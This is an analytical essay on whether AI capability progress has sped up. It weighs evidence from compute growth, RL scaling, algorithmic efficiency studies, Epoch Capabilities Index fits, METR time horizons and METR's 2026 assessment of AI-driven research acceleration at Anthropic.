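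Ord also thinks RL gives poor returns. On OpenAI's charts, 100 times more RL compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute at answering time raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that RL compute would have to grow roughly a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is about the increase from one GPT generation to the next.

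By that exchange rate, growing RL compute by three orders of magnitude contributes as much as growing pretraining compute by one. RL's 1,000-fold annual growth was therefore equivalent to tenfold growth in pretraining, but once RL is limited to fourfold growth, it will be equivalent to only 1.6-fold. If pretraining itself grows fourfold a year throughout, the combined contribution would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, halving the speed of progress from training compute. That would still be faster than the 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from pretraining alone before reasoning models.

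Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the exchange rate. Ord read it off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis, and better methods can change the slope. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate R after RL compute C with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

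R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, B the steepness, and C_mid the compute at which half the possible gain is reached. Epoch AI notes that the study's ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of a common alternative, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Developers also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the total cost. During Xiaomi's RL run, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on a programming benchmark rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6 and was still improving when the run ended.

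A more general reply is that capability depends on several inputs, and others can speed up when one slows. Methods are the obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advance over GPT-4o to a new method rather than to much more training compute. But a single invention raises capability only once, so sustaining faster growth takes a series of them. Methods show some sign of continuing to improve. OpenAI's models needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025 but 5 million in December, which cut the cost by about two-thirds.

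The computation models use when answering could also keep growing. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) attributes much of the recent speed-up to this computation and points out that some models now keep improving with far more computation per task than they used in training. For those models, the amount of RL does not set a hard limit on performance, although users pay for the extra computation on every task.

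Pretraining may have sped up as well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure does not depend on RL (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) fits a bent line to the figures and finds that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. If that lasts, pretraining could make up for slower growth in RL.

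If gains from RL slowed, the faster fall in pretraining loss would have a lot to make up for. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to RL. The faster fall in loss is also a very recent break in a series of only 13 models, and the loss data alone can't show whether it came from better methods or more compute. Measured capability was still rising at the faster pace in November 2026. This is consistent with other inputs having taken over from RL, but also with the leading developers' RL runs still having room for catch-up growth.

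## Whether breaks in compute were also breaks in capability

The breaks around 2010, 2015–2016, 2018 and 2020 are in training compute, whereas the 2024 break is in benchmark results. Treating the earlier breaks as precedents for 2024 assumes that capability changes pace when compute does. There is little evidence for this assumption, mainly because hardly any measure of capability covers the early years. In the best-documented case, image recognition in 2012, results improved sharply without an unusual amount of compute.

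### Effective compute

A model's performance depends on how much compute its developer uses and how efficiently the training methods use it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If new methods reach an old result with half the operations, efficiency has doubled.

Suppose that in one year compute grows fourfold and efficiency doubles, so effective compute grows eightfold. If compute only doubles the next year but efficiency quadruples, effective compute again grows eightfold, and results improve at the same rate despite the slowdown in compute. If both quadruple in the third year, effective compute grows sixteenfold, and results improve faster even though compute is growing no faster than in the first year.

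*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. This is the product of a 300,000-fold growth in compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. By the paper's definition, matching the systems of 2018 with the methods of 2012 would have taken 7.5 million times as much compute as the largest runs of 2012. Hernandez and Brown call the estimate speculative, partly because the efficiency gain comes from image recognition and the largest runs included game-playing systems.

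The scale used to measure capability also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss follows a power law in training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same percentage. If compute grows exponentially, the logarithm of the loss falls linearly over time, while the same models' scores on a single benchmark would follow an S-shaped curve.

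Chess ratings raise the same difficulty. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes decades of linear improvement in the Elo ratings of chess programs, while computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential improvement in quality. Data cannot settle this dispute. But a smooth change of scale cannot create a sudden jump, so a jump is safer evidence of a break than a gradual acceleration.

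### Image recognition in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per image, and its error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the results to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

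| Year | Winner | Error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as share of previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 1.3 (two years) | 37% (two years) |

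In the 2012 ImageNet competition, only AlexNet beat the previous year's winner. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the best result of 2011. AlexNet was a large network trained on GPUs, so its lead depended on computing power as well as its method. A year later, the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks.

The 2012 result looks like the start of a faster trend if progress is measured as a share of the remaining error, because by that measure the falls in 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's. In percentage points, it looks like a jump followed by slower progress. The proportional measure is more natural, since an error that is already small cannot keep falling by nine points a year. Better methods were not the only cause, because effort also rose. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined.

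AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's jump at about three years. Error had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, and AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken nearly four years at the earlier rate. The jump is four years if error is measured on a logarithmic scale, and six if the reciprocal of the error is used. None of these figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

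That threshold was very hard to meet. To be ten years ahead of the trend, AlexNet would have needed eleven years of progress in one. At the earlier rate, that meant cutting the error rate by 26.4 percentage points, more than the whole remaining error. On the reciprocal scale, an error rate of about 13% would have been enough. The earlier rate also comes from only two contests. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 26.8% instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been more than eight years ahead of the trend in percentage points, instead of three. The study shows that AlexNet's jump was modest by the standards of technological history, but it can't show that progress continued as before.

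The wider study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), examined 38 technological trends and found that 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Some trends also changed slope. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the printing press was invented, and the airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year before a 1956 flight and 129 mph a year after it. New technology can therefore change how fast an output grows, but these cases don't show how often faster growth in an input has that effect.

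Compute alone does not explain AlexNet's jump in performance, since a system published two months earlier had used more. Deep learning on graphics chips probably caused both the better results and the faster growth in compute. If so, the two breaks need not have happened at exactly the same time.

### Whether efficiency changed pace

To measure efficiency, Hernandez and Brown trained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Efficiency rose 4.3-fold up to GoogLeNet in 2014 and another tenfold over the next five years, a somewhat slower rate. But only six networks, including AlexNet, set efficiency records, which is too few to establish a slowdown.

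The result also depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. For many of the later networks, a smoother training schedule increased the measured gain two- to fourfold.

This method cannot measure AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems, because none of them had reached its accuracy. Any series that starts with a breakthrough has this problem, and it omits the gain where a break in capability is most likely. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities might account for a further efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. They also guess that DQN, the early Atari-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to play Go at AlphaGo's level.

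Other researchers estimate efficiency statistically from published results. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that efficiency doubled about every nine months. The 95% interval is 3.6 to 25.4 months, which includes the 16 months from the retraining experiments.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a similar approach to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law

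L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let better methods increase the effective values of N and D by a fixed percentage each year. The compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means that efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year.

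Because this model assumes a constant rate, Ho and colleagues tested separately for a break. They let the rate differ before and after a cut-off, which they set at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. The central estimate was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test could have missed a smaller one. If the change in 2017 was real, it came just before the growth of frontier compute slowed around 2018, and the two changes would have partly offset each other.

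### Steady gains from a few inventions

Efficiency can improve steadily without a steady supply of inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for about a decade of language models. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the leading older design, to the transformer, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

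The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated the results to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and data multiplies that by 3.7. On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

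The extrapolation is long, so small errors in the slopes would change the multipliers considerably. LSTMs have also had much less tuning than transformers. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, a gap they think better data or many small inventions could explain.

If they are roughly right, compute and efficiency are not separate causes of progress. A developer who trains the same transformer design on larger and larger runs gains a growing efficiency advantage over an LSTM without inventing anything. In one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, measured efficiency grows 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Faster growth in compute would therefore make efficiency appear to improve faster, even if the pace of invention stayed the same.

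### The revised scaling law of 2022

The better balance between model size and data came from a correction to the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their formula, in which the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer following it with 100 times as much compute would build a model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

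Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) after training more than 400 models. They found that parameters and training text should grow equally, so with 100 times as much compute, both should be ten times larger. The usual rule of thumb from their work is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher used only one or two. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

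*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the earlier error mainly to two choices. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that represent individual tokens, and they studied small models, in which those parameters are a large share of the total. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other researchers have also found that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates.

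Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss two- to fourfold at the scale of the largest models. When compute grows fourfold a year, that equals six months to a year of growth. The relationship between compute and performance changed, but the growth of training compute shows no break in 2022. The benefit also grows with scale, so it is not a simple one-off jump in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how closely many developers had followed the old formula, so the actual gain may have been smaller.

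### Time horizons from 2019

METR's series of time horizons is the longest general record of language-model capability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 12 frontier models released from 2019 to early 2025 on 170 tasks, most of them in software and research. They timed people on most of the tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. A single exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation.

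The time-horizon series starts too late to cover the compute breaks of 2010, 2015–2016 and 2018. It covers the slowdown in compute growth for leading language models around June 2020, from very roughly 25-fold to fivefold a year. That halved the growth rate on a log scale, so if the time horizon depended on compute alone, its doubling time should have roughly doubled.

The data are too sparse to test this. Only three of the models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) predate 2023. Since GPT-3 came out in May 2020, the pace before the slowdown can be estimated from only one interval, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

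These early measurements are also the least reliable. METR's original tasks took people at least a minute, and GPT-3 solved none of them, so METR wrote 66 very short tasks, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, to extend the trend back in time. METR could not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks and assigned it a score of zero on them. Because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, it tested substitutes. Few tasks fall in length between the short set and the longer ones, and models crossed that gap at about the time of GPT-4.

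GPT-2's time horizon was about 2 seconds and GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 200 days. If GPT-2's time horizon were actually 1 second, the doubling time would be about 180 days, and if it were 4 seconds, about 235 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger set of tasks, which lowers GPT-4's time horizon to 3.5 minutes and lengthens the doubling time to about 220 days. METR did not retest the three earlier models and combined their old scores with the new ones.

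Kwa and colleagues made one check that doesn't depend on the short tasks. They fitted a trend to how models from 2023 onward performed on the longer tasks, then extended it back to 2019. The trend had a doubling time of 172 days and agreed with the early measurements within the margin of error. This is some evidence against a large change of pace before 2023, but they didn't formally test for a break. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

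### How well compute precedents transfer

For each early change in compute, the available capability data either miss the date or cover it too thinly:

| Change in compute | Capability data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010, faster growth | Chess ratings, 1984–2018 | Regular rise, with a four-year jump in 2008 |
| 2015–2016, proposed jump | ImageNet, 2010–2017 | Error fell more slowly after 2015 |
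| About 2018, slower frontier growth | No suitable series | Unknown |
| About 2020, slower growth in language models | Time horizons, from 2019 | Two models up to the break |

Chess is one of the few areas with a long performance series that spans 2010. The ratings in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* come from thousands of games on standard hardware, so the computers used are fairly constant. But the leading programs of those years relied mainly on searching through possible moves, not on large training runs. Their steady progress is therefore weak evidence about deep learning.

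The slowdown on ImageNet after 2015 is weak evidence against a jump in capability, because errors were already below the human rate of about 5% and had little room to fall. AlphaGo, the program that supposedly opened the era of very large models, was a striking advance in one game. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* describes hardware as critical to AlphaGo's strength. This shows that computing power helped AlphaGo, but not that capability in general jumped in 2015.

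The smaller breaks might not have been visible even in good data. Suppose that efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year throughout, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If frontier compute growth slowed from 6.9-fold to 4.2-fold a year around 2018, capability growth would have slowed by only 17%. That is less than the uncertainty in METR's trend over six years, which is about 19% in either direction. The change around 2010 should have been much easier to see, because by the same calculation it would have raised the rate of progress about 1.8-fold.

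If efficiency gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, compute breaks affect capability more strongly. Their growth rates imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Slower compute growth would then also slow measured efficiency gains, and the 2018 slowdown would have reduced capability growth by 26%, the same percentage by which compute growth fell on a log scale.

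On either account, a lasting slowdown in compute growth should slow capability progress unless better methods compensate. Faster capability progress is much weaker evidence of faster compute growth, since AlexNet and the revised scaling law both improved results without unusual growth in compute. The long duration of the compute trend that began around 2010 is therefore good evidence about how long developers can keep increasing compute, but not about how long a faster capability trend lasts. No general capability series goes back far enough to show whether progress sped up in 2010, let alone whether it then settled at a new rate.

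## The break that came with reasoning models, and whether it has settled

The faster growth in capability scores since 2024 looks like both a jump in level and a steeper slope. The first reasoning models scored several points above the trend of older models, and their successors improved faster. The size of the speed-up is less certain than the usual figures imply, because the estimate depends heavily on one older model, GPT-4. The faster trend held for most of two years, until results in November 2026 gave some sign that growth was speeding up again.

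### Three estimates of the speed-up

Epoch AI has measured the change three times. In December 2025, it fitted a line with one bend to record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2021 and found that growth had risen from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A similar fit to METR's time horizons showed that growth was 40% faster from October 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight trend shapes predicted later models' results on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics problems, and an index from WeirdML V2. A single straight line predicted best only on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. On the other three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as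 fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

If companies release models more often, an analyst who counts every release as a data point can mistake the busier schedule for faster progress. Epoch AI also checked for this in its April study. The main conclusions held when it repeated the comparison with scores interpolated day by day, and again with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

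In September 2026, Epoch AI again fitted two lines, this time to newer ECI scores. One line is fitted to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The other is fitted to ten older models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

| Analysis | Shape | Old rate | New rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, ECI | One line with a bend in April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.9 |
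| December 2025, time horizons | One line with a bend in October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |
| April 2026, three of four measures | Two separate lines | – | – | 2 to 3 |
| September 2026, ECI | Two separate lines | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |

On the September lines, the jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of growth at the old rate. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. By the end of February 2025, the gap had widened to 8.3 points.

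Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 the "reasoning" line tracks the frontier as a whole. Reasoning and non-reasoning models can be compared at the same date only in the five and a half months before that.

### How much the old rate depends on GPT-4

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. The first model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later, and GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 a year after that. The top score among older models therefore rose 0.3 points in one year and 11 in the next. A straight line fitted to all ten of the best older models rises 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, the line rises 10.8 points a year, and the reasoning models' rate of 14.2 points a year is only 1.3 times as fast.

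Simply dropping GPT-4 from the data would be a mistake, because the slow year after its release did happen, at least among models that companies released. But a trend line that starts with an exceptional model will be too flat, just as AlphaGo Zero flattened the trend for very large models. The December 2025 analysis started with models from before GPT-4, and its estimate of the old rate, 8.3, falls between the other two.

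The old rate was therefore between 6 and 11 points a year, and the speed-up between 1.3-fold and 2.2-fold. If progress fell back to the old rate, it would add 32 points over three years at 10.8 points a year, but only 19 at 6.4. A forecaster who expects this slowdown and assumes an old rate of 6 points a year is using the lowest available estimate.

### Why the break seems to come before o1-preview

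The trend line in the December analysis bends on 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The 90% interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before that release. Taken literally, these dates mean that reasoning models came too late to have started the acceleration.

The method could have produced the early date, because it required the two parts of Epoch AI's line to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024, a continuous line has to start climbing earlier to reach the new level. The September 2026 lines show how large this effect could be. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the older models' line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A continuous line fitted to data that followed those two lines exactly would also tend to bend well before o1-preview.

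But there is also evidence that progress did speed up early. The older models were gaining about 11 points a year from February 2024 onward. METR's time horizons show the same thing. The longest had been about 9 minutes, for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes in June 2024. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes that October, ahead of o1-preview at 22. Neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model.

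Both explanations are probably partly right. The early date is poor evidence that reasoning models didn't cause the jump, since a jump would have made the estimated date earlier. But some of the faster growth began without reasoning models. It may have come from better training of ordinary models, or only from other companies passing GPT-4 after a year of trying, and the scores would look the same either way.

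### Mathematics, programming and the scale

The three measures that show a speed-up overlap a good deal, so they are not three independent confirmations. Epoch AI's benchmark data for the ECI include FrontierMath and a set of mock AIME problems, both of which are also in the mathematics index. METR's tasks come mostly from software.

Epoch AI warns in its April study that the gains lie mainly in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers, and that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up. The lack of a detected speed-up on WeirdML V2 fits this concern, since developers have not focused on training models to work with so few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could easily have gone undetected.

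More recent results confirm that models are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new METR tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

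However, these results measure ability in 2026 and give little evidence of how fast it is growing. Models can be bad at judging arguments and still be improving at it twice as fast as their predecessors did. To find out whether the speed-up was limited to checkable tasks, researchers would need scores on uncheckable ones going back to 2023. Epoch AI says the main limitation of its study is the shortage of benchmarks that cover such a long span of models.

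Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months at one company is a short record, and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that useful work grows at the rate ECI scores do.

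Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale. If Lewis is right, nobody can say that progress doubled in speed.

This objection weakens the evidence for a change in slope more than the evidence for a jump, because stretching the scale cannot change the order of the models. The reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, ahead of GPT-4.5, the last and best of the older, non-reasoning kind, which scored 137.6 two months later.

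### Time horizons since 2024

METR's time horizons have also grown faster since 2024. The size of the speedup again depends on the starting point, and on the last model included. The table uses the METR measurements in the December 2025 analysis.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) to o1-preview (September 2024) | 6.4 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1-preview | 8.8 months |
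| o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 3.9 months |

Growth sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 when measured from GPT-2, in line with the 40% found in December 2025, and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 when measured from GPT-4. The choice of starting point probably explains much of the difference between the December result and the April one, which compared trends from 2023 onward. Growth from GPT-4 to o1-preview was slow relative to the whole record, so a study that starts with that period finds a larger acceleration afterwards. The last two rows end only five days apart, but choosing between them changes the doubling time by more than a month.

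Later estimates are close to the fast end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early 2026 revision, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training compute. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before the November 2026 update and reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially after it.

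The measurements have become less reliable as the tasks have grown longer. METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and for many long tasks the human time is an estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

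ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. METR's original method uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. Counting failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

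An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The newest models, which complete these tasks, would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true growth would be faster.

### The November 2026 scores

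Two models that were not available when Epoch AI fitted its September trend line have since scored above it. For 12 November 2026, the line gives an ECI score of 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The line does not reach 174 until April 2027, about five months later.

These scores are strong evidence against a return to the old pace. If growth had dropped to 6.4 points a year after Claude Fable 5 in June, the November record would have been around 165. At 10.8 points a year, it would have been around 166 or 167.

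The two models' scores are much weaker evidence that growth has sped up. The interval's upper limit for Fable 5.2's release date was about 173.9, so its score, which Epoch AI rounded to 174, could be above or below that limit. The two models also don't count as two tests, because the interval applies to the next model that sets a record, and GPT-6.2 Astra only matched one. Both scores come from the same collection of benchmarks, so a flaw in the benchmarks would affect both.

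The index has also changed since September. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds results, and the newest models' scores change the most. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Epoch AI's newsletter put it at 169 on 11 November. If scores near the top have drifted up by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September version, well inside the interval. Some drift is unsurprising because Epoch AI fixes only the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

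The months before November are another reason for caution. In Epoch AI's September data, no model set a new record after Claude Fable 5 in June. By the start of September the trend line had reached 165 and the record was still 162.5, so a forecaster might have suspected a slowdown. Ten weeks later the record was six points above the line. Frontier scores rise in steps, so someone who checks the trend right after a large step will tend to see an acceleration.

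### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Stronger evidence of a further speed-up comes from Anthropic, which invited METR to study how far AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. The data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and the benchmark scores of unreleased Anthropic models. METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

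The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR concluded more broadly that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. That interval excludes an unchanged rate but includes a fairly modest speedup. The estimate also applies only to what METR calls well-specified tasks, so the doubts about harder-to-check work apply here too.

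Anthropic's own estimates were similar, although its public statements were more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

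METR tentatively thinks that AI assistance now causes most of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what this would require. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally in improving methods, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold.

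The match is less impressive than it looks, because the squaring assumes that labour and compute matter equally. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, the factor would be cubed, and the required speed-up would be 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for harder problems. The calculation shows that METR's view is possible if AI has made researchers far faster, but informal reports from staff are weak evidence that it has.

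Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons directly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose where redactions affected its conclusions. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in favour of the finding.

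### Whether the whole frontier has sped up again

A single company's progress can speed up because it is catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI's September data allow a rough check for this by comparing Anthropic's best public model over time with the best from any developer. Both series start with Claude 3 Opus, which held the overall record in February 2024, and end with Claude Fable 5, which took it in June 2026. The Anthropic series is split at Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) and the overall series at GPT-5 Pro (7 October 2025).

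| Best model from | Up to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 points a year | 22.4 points a year | 1.7 |
| Any developer | 14.8 points a year | 18.2 points a year | 1.2 |

In autumn 2025 Anthropic's best model was 3.4 points behind GPT-5 Pro, and by June 2026 it was in front. Part of Anthropic's faster growth was therefore catching up, and the frontier as a whole sped up much less. The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on Fable 5, which scored nearly five points more than Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier. If the Anthropic series ends with Opus 4.8, the estimate falls from 1.7 to 1.3. Mowshowitz concedes that, based only on public models, one could argue that Mythos, the model family that includes Fable, was a one-off step and not a lasting change of rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out, since including the latest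 of them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

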